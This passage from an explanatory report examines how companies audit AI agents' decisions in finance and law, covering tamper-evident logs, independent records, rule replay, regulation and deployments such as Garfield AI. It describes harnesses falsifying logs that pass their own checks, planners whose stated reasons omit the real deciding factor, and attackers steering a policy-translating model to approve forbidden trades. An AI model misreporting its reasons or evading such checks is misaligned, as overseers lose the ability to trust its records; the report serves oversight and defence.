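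The record should also include the refused proposal. Without it, the auditor would not learn that the agent had first tried to pay a fraudster. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy check blocked an email and a person approved the agent's rewritten version. The paper also shows that one missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an action met a policy, however many events the log contains. If the validator had not recorded when the supplier's account last changed, nobody could tell whether the payment met the rule on recent changes. In the paper's tests, checking actions beforehand and keeping protected records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so leaving fields out would save little time.

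Who recorded the approval also matters, though even a valid approval does not show what the approver understood. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. Zhao treats this as a violation, provided the server's log is complete. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable".

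### Protecting the log

A company can make its decision records more reliable in several ways:

- **Write each entry as the event happens.** Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, log a tool call before it runs and again when it finishes. A crash in between leaves an entry without its partner.
- **Put one case identifier on every entry.** An auditor can then collect everything about invoice 7731 from several systems.
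- **Chain the entries together with hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes.
- **Keep the log where the agent cannot write.** Otherwise a hijacked agent could edit its own history.

*Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed limits on agents' actions, gives the usual formula for a hash chain. *Mandato* computes the fingerprint of each entry as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

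where rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If somebody changes 48,000 to 4,800 in the fifth entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting it breaks the link to the sixth.

Somebody who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, lets operators store the latest fingerprint outside the log. This copy also helps detect whether somebody has cut entries off the end, because the shortened chain still passes its own check, as *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges about its log. A hash chain can still allow a company to erase personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the fingerprints cover digests of the data rather than the encrypted data, so the operator can erase the data and still verify the chain.

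A chain protects only the entries written to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly offers no guarantee that every event reaches the log. Entries can go missing by accident, as they did in Jing's tests when several programs wrote at once.

### A second account of the same events

The harness, the program that runs a model and calls its tools, normally also writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. When they made one harness falsify 28 logs, omitting a model reply from 14 and adding an invented sentence to the other 14, all 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

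Even careful readers often missed alterations to the logs. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, a panel of volunteers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The best of three AI models that read the logs flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. The models could usually name the fault the agent had worked on, but they overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

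Dai and colleagues detected alterations to a harness's log by having a separate program keep a second record. This program logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes and file changes that followed. The researchers then compared the two records, looking for events missing from the harness's log and for events that appeared only there. With comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also found that an unmodified harness, SWE-agent, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs.

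The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers tested their own ledger. A second record can also be false. When a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, the log of model traffic also showed a pass. Only the separately recorded exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, revealed the change.

An auditor can check the decision records for payments against the bank statement. Both should list the same payments. But the bank can't confirm that a manager approved a payment, so the approval system needs its own log, which neither the planner nor the executor can write to.

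### Replaying a rule and rerunning a model

An auditor can check a rule-based verdict by running the rules again. For invoice 7731, the auditor loads policy version 12, enters the recorded facts and should get "deny" for the first account and "ask" for the second. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify decisions this way, after checking the signatures on the facts. The auditor has to use the facts as recorded, because the supplier may have changed banks since. But a replay reproduces any mistake in those facts, so a matching verdict doesn't show that the company paid the right account.

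Rerunning a model may not reproduce its original decision or the tool calls that led to it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared the decisions and tool calls in 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks. In one set of data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In a case with a negative trade price, every run quarantined the record, but only one called the tool that escalates to a person. In three compliance cases, another model made the same sequence of calls on every run but did not always reach the same decision.

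Such percentages depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. The models are old, and some of the recorded decisions may be defaults the software filled in when it could not read an answer.

The company may no longer have the model it used for the decision. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier refusal. Han adds that staying on one version of a provider-hosted model does not preserve everything else that affects its output.

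A company that runs its own model has more control over whether a rerun reproduces the original output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of a model's output tokens, and other research that got identical output on fixed hardware. This makes reruns more useful for finding errors. But an identical rerun only shows that the model would make the same proposal again, and the auditor may still not know why the model made it.

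### Whether the planner's reasons are real

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An auditor may be tempted to read it as the cause of the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the reasoning faithful if the information in the prompt affects the answer by way of the written reasoning:

prompt → reasoning → answer

If some of the information affects the answer directly, the written reasoning can leave out what mattered most.

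Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

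*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work suggesting that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A planner's notes may therefore be more informative about a long delivery dispute than about a quick yes-or-no recommendation. Reviews of the earlier research disagree about whether larger models are more or less faithful.

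This matters little for invoice 7731, because the payment was permissible whatever the planner's reasons were, but it matters much more when someone is entitled to know the reason for a decision. If a lender's planner recommended refusing an applicant and cited a short employment history when the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode, the record would accurately reproduce what the planner cited, but the reason would be wrong.

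A lender can test a stated reason by changing the factor given as decisive and running the case again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes this method. Here the lender would enter a longer employment history. If the planner still recommended refusal, its stated reason would be wrong or incomplete. The lender would need the original model and would have to run it several times, because the answer could also change by chance.

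### What the law asks for

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to disclose its main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Citing "internal standards" is not enough under the regulation's text, quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*. A lender also can't tick the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the factor used, according to the regulation's appendix as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

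The duty does not require a full explanation. The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If the score was borderline and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both.

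When a lender uses an agent, it is important to know which component made the decision. If a fixed rule refused the applicant because of a recent bankruptcy, the decision record contains the factor the lender has to disclose. If the planner weighed the whole file and recommended refusal, the lender has only the planner's account of what it considered. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular that applied the duty to disclose to AI, but Guda and colleagues point out that the duty itself is in Regulation B and remains in force.

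Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, but it does not require them to record the reasons for decisions. The requirement starts to apply in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation using the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must keep them for at least six months, which may be too short for an auditor who arrives a year later. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore log a great deal and still be unable to show that a person approved a payment.

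### A deployment in consumer credit

Guda and colleagues report on agents that run Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that financial firms make on new customers, for a US consumer credit product. An orchestrating agent coordinates checks on identity documents, credit-bureau data and bank-transfer policy, then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant. A layer between the agents and their tools authorises and logs each call.

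The previous process, which combined fixed rules with manual review, handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and human reviewers finished the rest within a week. The study gives no error rates, so the speed doesn't show that the decisions were right. The operational records are confidential, and the researchers deployed the system themselves.

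From this experience they derive five "control invariants", conditions that must hold in every case:

| Invariant | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case identifier, with no gaps in the sequence |
| Least-privilege tool access | The agent uses only the tools allowed for its role and task |
| Current-policy grounding | Every policy lookup uses an approved version that is in force |
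| Redaction before the model | The model receives selected fields without personal data, never raw documents |
| Reconstruction | An auditor can recover the tools, policy, redactions and deciding factors from the case identifier alone |

A program checks the log before the system saves a decision. Guda and colleagues prove that this program returns "complete" if and only if all five invariants hold, and that any other result sends the case to a person. The theorem assumes that:

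- no tool call or model call bypasses the controls
- the log has a field for everything the invariants test
- the permission settings, policy labels and redaction software are correct
- the redaction software runs where the law allows the data to be
- nobody can alter the log unnoticed

The result follows closely from the design, because the program tests for the same conditions that define compliance. It is mainly useful for spelling out what a company would have to get right. Guda and colleagues make clear that the result proves that an auditor can reconstruct a decision, not that the decision was correct.

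In their algorithm, the step that makes the decision also supplies the factors behind it, and that step may use a model. If the model misreports those factors, the record can still pass as complete. They propose a later check that compares the recorded factors with those the policy implies. This would catch some misreported factors, but not false ones that fit the policy.

The study also reports three failures, which are probably its most useful evidence.

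The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy was waiting for human sign-off, so the agent kept retrieving the old one and putting customers through a check they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The study inconsistently describes the sign-off step as both a cause of the delay and a remedy introduced afterwards. Either way, the log could have shown no error, because the old version was still marked as approved. The researchers suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer version is awaiting approval.

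The first version logged its tool calls but not which applicant each call concerned, so an auditor who started from a refusal could not find the documents and checks behind it. The team had to change every tool to accept a case identifier and retest each one. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct the tool calls for any case.

The product required both a working phone number and an email address for security checks. About one in nine applicants had only one of these and could not proceed, however creditworthy they were. They never entered the pipeline, so an audit of its decision records would not find them. The headline result also excludes them. If four in five admitted cases finished the same day, that is about 71% of all applicants.

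### Is a record of approvals an explanation?

People disagree about whether a complete record of approvals also explains the decision. It does when the recorded rule determined the outcome. If a lender's code rejects any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, the applicant's debts and income explain the refusal. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain why the limit is 40%.

The record does not let an auditor reconstruct the decision when the rules only set conditions for a judgment made elsewhere. Suppose the rules let the planner refuse any application as long as it has used the current policy and a manager has approved the refusal. The record could show that every refusal met both conditions without giving a reliable reason why the planner refused any of the applications. Han similarly distinguishes reproducing a decision from explaining it, since a bank might perfectly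 rerun a money-laundering check without learning why the system escalated the case.

Companies that must explain their decisions to the people affected would do better to let the planner gather facts and leave the decision to code, or to a person who records the factors they used. They would lose some of the flexibility that made them want a model, and an auditor would learn little from a person's approval if that person barely reviewed the case.

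### How to test reconstruction

Zhao proposes a test but has not run it. Testers would plant known violations in a set of cases and keep a complete reference copy. They would then delete fields, entries or the independent record and give auditors the rest. They would measure how often the auditors reached the right verdict, correctly answered "undecidable" or wrongly reported a violation, and how long each check took.

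To cover the planner's reasons as well, an outside team could run a few hundred invoices and credit applications through two agents, one with separate components and one with a single loop. Both should use the same model and the same kind of independent log, so that any difference comes from the separation. The testers would first rerun each case, changing one fact at a time, to see which facts altered the planner's proposal. Auditors who had never seen the system would then use only the records and policies to reconstruct the action, the approval, and the policy and facts, and to name the fact that mattered most to the planner.

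Separating the roles would have proved useful for auditing if auditors correctly reconstructed many more actions and approvals than they did for the single loop. If auditors who saw the planner's stated reasons also identified the facts that determined its decision much more often than auditors who saw the same records without those reasons, the reasons would deserve more weight than current research supports.

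## Use in regulated finance

Banks implement separation of duties through maker-checker approval. One employee (the maker) enters a payment or a change to a customer's account, and the system holds it until a second employee (the checker) approves it. For invoice 7731, an agent was the maker and the finance manager who approved it was the checker.

An automated trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so people are too slow to check them. US brokers must therefore put risk controls between the program and the market, and in practice software applies these controls. Brokers have used them for more than a decade, so the record of their failures is longer than that of any AI agent.

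### Checks between a trading program and the market

Some brokers let customers trade directly on exchanges under the broker's identity. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains that it adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, because it feared that not all of these brokers were controlling the risks. According to *Market Access*, a page by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, the rule effectively prohibits "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's controls.

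Suppose a fund's trading program sends its broker an order to buy 20,000 shares at up to 52 dollars each. The last trade was at 50 dollars, and the fund has already used 4.2 million dollars of its 5 million dollar credit limit. The table shows how the broker's software might apply the rule's checks, as listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The figures are invented.

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
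|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.2 million dollars in use plus 1.04 million for this order, against a limit of 5 million | Reject |
| Price | 52 dollars, against a ceiling 10% above the last trade (55 dollars) | Pass |
| Size | 20,000 shares, against a maximum of 50,000 | Pass |
| Duplicates | This order, against others sent in the past second | Pass |
| Restrictions | The share, against a list of those the fund may not trade | Pass |
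| Access | The program's account, against a list of approved accounts | Pass |

The order would take the fund over its credit limit, so the software rejects it before it reaches the exchange. If a misplaced decimal point had turned 52 dollars into 520, the price check would have rejected it too. The rule specifies the kinds of check but lets the broker choose "appropriate" limits. It also requires the broker to send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and to review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify the controls.

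This is very close to a rule-based validator. An order is a structured action with only a few fields, the trading program cannot change the limits, and the software decides whether to allow the order before it has any effect. The check does not depend on how the program chose the order, so a broker could replace the program with a language model and keep the same controls. The broker would probably have to keep them, because FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and says that securities law applies to generative AI as it does to any other tool.

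In two respects the rule demands more than many agent validators provide. Credit limits apply to a customer's orders in total, whereas Tallam's complaint about existing policy engines was that they judge each request alone. The broker must also keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot run them on its own orders. (A customer that is itself a registered broker may take over some of the other checks, under a written contract, if it knows the end client better.)

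The checks would contain a language model's mistakes less effectively than a conventional trading program's. An agent may have to interpret a request such as "reduce our exposure to energy". If it sells a normal quantity of the wrong company's shares at a fair price, the order passes every check in the table. The rule limits how much a bad order can cost, but it was not meant to establish what the customer wanted.

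### How brokers' checks fail

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems at brokers that already had such controls:

- Some set limits at levels that made no sense for their business, or could not show why they had chosen them.
- Some left certain types of order out of their price checks, such as orders to trade at the day's closing price.
- Some had no adequate procedure for approving changes to a limit during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases ended.
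- Some used several separate control systems and never looked at the combined risk.
- Some let an exchange set their limits, or used a vendor's tool without understanding how it worked.

FINRA doesn't report how common these problems are. In most of them, the software could have worked as configured and still let a harmful order through. An agent's validator can have the same gaps. Parallax, for example, exempts email and file deletion from one of its checks by default. A company that buys a validator along with its agent could also end up with limits the vendor chose.

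FINRA also describes better practice, in which a "hard" block stops an order and a "soft" block holds it until an employee decides whether to release it. Employees follow written steps and record their reasons for releasing an order, and a supervisor reviews those reasons separately. Few of the agent systems described so far include a second review like this, although it would help a company notice if its approvers started approving everything.

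### What is in use with AI agents

There is much less public evidence about agents in regulated finance. In the January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert described agents at FINRA's member firms as moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". Ruppert lists six types that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that investigate possible fraud and agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert names no firms and does not explain who or what approves a trade.

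Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service. Broader adoption figures can overstate how much firms use AI for high-impact actions. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), 95% of large financial firms have widely deployed newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. But FINRA found that its members mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which involves no high-impact action.

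Two of the more detailed cases appear in GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest in separating proposal from approval, including a prototype and a pending patent.

The first case comes from the FSB's draft report. An agent at a bank proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud team approves each rule before the bank uses it. Sprung presents this as proof that separation is compatible with better performance. The planner and the human validator are indeed separate, but the team approves rules rather than individual decisions. One approved rule might block thousands of payments, including legitimate ones that nobody on the team has looked at. Approving rules makes good use of reviewers' time if they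 first test each rule on past payments.

The second is an agent for investigating financial crime, which the financial technology company FIS and Anthropic are developing with two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank. Amalgamated describes its part as an initial pilot in which human investigators keep authority over decisions, including whether to file a suspicious activity report. FIS promises traceable and auditable decisions. Sprung points out that a traceable decision may mean only that the system logs what the model did, and that it matters more whether an action can happen without approval. The announcements, as Sprung describes them, do not make clear whether it can.

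The table labels each case by how far it has got and which roles are separate.

| Case | Status | What is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on credit applicants (Guda and colleagues) | Deployed, according to the people who deployed it | A layer between the agents and their tools authorises each call |
| Fraud-detection rules | Case study in the FSB's draft; unclear whether it is a pilot | The planner and a human validator |
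| FIS and Anthropic's financial-crime agent | Piloted; the controls are vendor claims | People decide on filings; unclear who holds the credentials |
| Trade execution agents (Ruppert) | Early use or exploration; no firm named | Unknown |
| GOLDAi's prototype | Vendor claim | All three roles, by design |

Even the deployed case falls short of full separation. Guda and colleagues report that the company's system for managing staff access could not limit an account to one agent's task. The agents therefore ran on service accounts with far more access than they needed, and reviewers found permissions that no job could justify. If an agent had bypassed the authorising layer, its account's permissions would have done little to limit what it could do.

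### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised. Whoever carries out the payment can compare the request with the mandate, which moves part of the check outside the company that runs the agent. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol around such mandates. The protocol is a specification, so it describes how the check is meant to work but not how many payments go through it.

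In the invoice case, the finance manager would sign a mandate to pay 48,000 dollars to S-204's account on file for invoice 7731. If the agent requested a payment to another account, the bank would refuse the request because it didn't match the mandate. This is a bound approval that does not depend on the company's own executor working properly.

The signature proves who approved the payment and that nobody has changed the details since, but it does not prove that the account belongs to the supplier. The verified authorisations in Goujon's model have the same limitation.

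A mandate can also be too broad. If the manager authorises the agent to buy up to 50,000 dollars of machine parts this month, the agent still chooses the seller, the parts and the price. The mandate then works like a spending limit, and a validator has to check each purchase.

### What supervisors ask for

None of the US texts on AI in finance requires a firm to separate planner, validator and executor. Rule 15c3-5 comes closest because it requires a check before every order, but it applies only to brokers with market access and does not mention AI.

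The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026. It sets out how US banks, mainly those with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, should develop, test and monitor the models behind their decisions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank has an agent propose payments and fixed rules check them, both the planner and the validator may therefore be out of scope. But if one of the rules uses a conventional fraud score, the model that calculates the score is probably in scope. Sprung similarly concludes that banks should consider each component and its function separately.

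The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, so the exclusion matters less than it might seem. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law. Under the footnote, banks are to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the regulators have promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

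The principle of "effective challenge" in SR 26-2 resembles separation of duties. Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to force changes, examine a model critically from development onwards. A bank could voluntarily apply this principle to an agent to get an independent opinion of the agent as a whole, but the experts would not be checking each payment.

FINRA's oversight report lists the risk that agents act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggests that firms may wish to consider where to involve a person and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. Ruppert's post states that it creates no new requirements.

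The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) published a draft in June and asked, among other things, whether it struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. It published the final version on October 15. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

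The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to the report, as quoted by PYMNTS, an agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or prompts. This is a good reason to adapt maker-checker before applying it to agents. A bank can trust an experienced maker more over time, but an agent's good record may mean little after an update.

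A trigger for human approval is equivalent to the "ask" verdict. The press accounts mention no requirement for a separate component to apply the trigger, which could be a serious gap. If the agent itself decides whether a trigger applies, the bank risks the missed escalations that Pacella and colleagues found.

### Two objections to the FSB's draft

GOLDAi's submission argues that the draft relied too much on watching how agents behave. The draft accepted that people cannot monitor agents in real time at scale, and suggested that firms might need a second AI to help. Sprung objects that a second AI can report an agent's actions but cannot give the agent the bank's authority to act. The submission therefore recommends that models may propose actions, but the institution decides, and systems carry out only what it has decided. Each decision would leave a record that an outsider could replay.

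This is the same separation of planner, validator and executor under different names, and it has the same weak point. Sprung allows models to extract the facts a decision depends on, provided the bank validates them, but validating them is the hard part. Sprung reports only that a working version meets its own specification, and does not claim evidence that it works better than other designs.

MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* raises a problem that separation inside one bank cannot solve. The consultation draft warned that banks relying on the same models might all trade the same way, but it did not apply this point to the controls. If many banks bought the same validator model, wording that led it to approve a fraudulent payment at one bank would also work at the others. Each bank might measure its own planner and validator, find that their errors rarely overlap, and still be exposed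 to the same attack.

### Financial rules as mathematical proofs

In *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), Rashie and Rashi propose a stricter kind of rule-based validator, which allows a trade only if software can prove that it complies with the rules. They use Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks mathematical proofs. The system would work like this:

1. Compliance officers write a policy in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital".
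2. Aristotle, a model from the company Harmonic AI, translates the policy into Lean. Lean rejects faulty code, and Aristotle repairs it.
3. An agent proposes a trade, for example 50,000 Apple shares at the market price.
4. An orchestrator, which is software between the agent and the market, intercepts the proposal and adds facts such as the capital available.
5. The orchestrator turns this into a mathematical statement that the trade satisfies the policy, and the kernel tries to verify it.
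6. If the kernel succeeds, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise the system blocks it and logs the error.

For the example policy, the statement to prove is

q × p ≤ 0.1 × C

where q is the number of shares, p is the price and C is the available capital. Only q comes from the agent. An order at the market price doesn't state a price, so the orchestrator has to supply both p and C.

Suppose C is $100 million, so the limit is $10 million. At a price of $250, the trade is worth $12.5 million, and the system should block it. If the orchestrator uses an old price of $190, the trade appears to be worth $9.5 million, and Lean proves that it complies. The proof is valid, but it relies on the wrong price. FINRA addresses this problem in its guidance on market access, advising brokers to choose their reference prices carefully and have a substitute ready when one is missing.

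A proof can also be about the wrong rule. Rashie and Rashi say the translation into Lean is the system's main weakness, because an attacker might get Aristotle to label a forbidden action as a permitted one, and the kernel would then approve it. They propose a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. This would help with inconsistent labels but not with an unclear policy. The example policy limits each trade to 10% of the available capital. If the system recalculates the available capital after every trade, an agent could make ten trades of 9% each and spend 61% of the original amount, and Lean would correctly approve all ten. Rule 15c3-5 requires limits on the total, so a broker that relied on this policy alone would not comply.

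The SEC's 2010 rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, not certain to prevent every violation. It therefore does not support Rashie and Rashi's argument that a language model used as a filter could never satisfy the SEC because it might always miss something. The rule's phrase "direct and exclusive control" concerns who runs the checks. The rule does not demand a proof, though a broker could still have trouble defending a model as its only safeguard. The SEC published the rule two years before Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012, so the rule could not have been a response to that failure, as the paper suggests. Knight's loss is better evidence that requiring checks does not ensure that they work.

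For a simple limit, Lean adds little to ordinary code, which can compare two numbers just as reliably. Proofs are more useful for showing that something holds in every possible case. Rashie and Rashi cite Amazon's use of Lean to prove that prohibitions in Cedar always override permissions. A bank could similarly try to prove that no sequence of permitted trades exceeds its total limit. The attempt would fail for the example policy, revealing the flaw before any trade took place.

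The system also labels a trade "refuted" both when it proves that the trade breaks the rules and when it only fails to prove that the trade complies. This makes no difference for simple arithmetic, which Lean can prove or disprove, but with a complicated policy the software might fail to find a proof for a legal action. Blocking the action is the safe choice for a trade. It is more troubling in lending, where Rashie and Rashi want a model to turn the failed proof into the explanation given to a refused borrower. If the proof failed for a technical reason, that explanation could be false.

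Rashie and Rashi have published code and a demonstration but report no test results. Their figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, not from tests of their own system, so it doesn't support their claim that the design is fast enough for high-frequency trading. They also promise to make a bank "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", which is far more than a proof of this kind can guarantee.

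The plan's first stage is more modest and well worth doing. The system would judge an agent's trades without blocking any, and the bank would compare the system's verdicts with those of its compliance staff. The staff would have to look up prices and balances themselves for the comparison to reveal wrong facts as well as wrong translations. If they used the orchestrator's figures, they would approve the same bad trades as the system.

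## Use in legal work and employment decisions

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses software to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, calls it the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised. The SRA approved it in May 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

Suppose supplier S-204 is in England and the buyer refuses to pay invoice 7802, for £9,000, because half the parts were missing. The supplier could use Garfield to claim the money. The table shows how the claim would move through the system. It is based on accounts by Garfield's founders, the solicitor Philip Young and the technologist Daniel Long, in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* and in the *Daniel Long* and *Introducing Garfield AI* episodes of the firm's own podcast, Litigating AI.

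| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice and contract for dates, amounts and line items | Language models |
| Check the £10,000 limit and the deadline for suing, usually six years | Ordinary code |
| Correct anything the models misread | Client |
| Work out which options are open at this stage | Ordinary code |
| Choose a polite reminder, a formal letter or a court claim | Client |
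| Prepare the document | Ordinary code, with facts from the models |
| Approve the document | Client, who also pays for it, and then Young |
| Send it to the debtor or the court | Ordinary code |

The founders call the code an expert system, and Young says it controls what the language models can do. Long says they put as much as possible into code because models are unlikely to be right every time. Garfield is closest to the fixed workflow described earlier, because no model plans the claim. Young drew the possible paths as a flowchart, and the client picks from the options the code offers at each point.

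The same code checks the deadline and sends the documents, so part of the validator is in the same component as the executor. But two people have to approve a document before it goes out, and the models that read the invoice cannot send anything.

### What the client and the solicitor can catch

The code applies the £10,000 limit to whatever amount the models extract. If a model read £19,000 as £9,000, the claim would pass. Garfield guards against this by showing clients how it has interpreted their documents, for example that it has treated a company number on an invoice as the client's own. A supplier would probably notice if the amount on its own invoice had been misread.

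The supplier is less reliable as a check on facts that hurt its case. It might not mention the short delivery, and the invoice and contract would not show it. Young reviews the uploaded documents and the supplier's conversation with the system, so he might not learn of it until the buyer filed a defence. Because the supplier both provides the facts and approves the document, the separation is weaker than when a finance manager checks a clerk's payment.

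Young describes one client who recovered about £7,000 after spending a total of four minutes on the platform. That may be long enough to check a letter asking for payment of an invoice, but it would not be long enough for a witness statement.

Whether one solicitor can review every output depends on volume. In 2025 the Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, reported that Young was personally checking everything the system produced, but that this would not be viable if the firm grew quickly. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) found no other solicitor listed at the firm. Slaughter and May report Garfield as saying that clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year. That is about ten a week, which one solicitor could plausibly handle, though a single claim can produce many documents.

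Garfield also says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for its users. Neither figure measures how well the checks work, and the firm does not say how many mistakes clients or Young caught or missed. Long says the team spends most of its time on testing, which includes having a language model play clients with and without valid debts. This can expose errors in the workflow, but simulated clients may not make the same mistakes as real ones.

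In 2026 a freelance consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court with Garfield's help. The system prepared the claim, the reply to the defence and four witness statements. According to Slaughter and May, the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and a human barrister argued it. The judge had to decide whom to believe, which Garfield's rules for checking deadlines and amounts could not settle.

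### Checking a citation

Garfield cannot propose case law, which the SRA identifies as a high-risk area because language models sometimes invent cases. The safest rule for a validator is to remove an operation altogether. This is workable for small debt claims because they rarely need case law, but most other litigation does.

Invented citations are now common enough for researchers to catalogue. Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) cites a list of 1,641 legal decisions that involve material made up by AI. It also cites a brief written with ChatGPT in which 21 of 23 quotations were false. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, a 2026 US federal appeals case, lawyers cited cases that did not exist, attributed quotations to the wrong sources and misrepresented real cases. They then denied using AI and blamed typing errors, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails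 On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026).

Each of those errors needs a different check. Suppose a model drafts a brief for the supplier of invoice 7802 and cites a case in which a buyer had to pay in full despite a short delivery.

| Question | How to check | Can code do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up its name, court and year in a database | Yes |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text of the judgment | Yes |
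| Is it still good law? | Look for later cases that overruled it | Partly, because a later court may have rejected only one of its points |
| Does it support the argument? | Read the judgment and compare the facts | No |

The last check requires judgment because a court's decision depends on particular facts. In the cited case, the buyer might have agreed in writing to pay the whole price before the last parts arrived. If the judge relied on that agreement, the case gives little support to a supplier whose buyer never made one. Code that compared the name, year and quotation with the database would still approve the citation, because all three would be correct.

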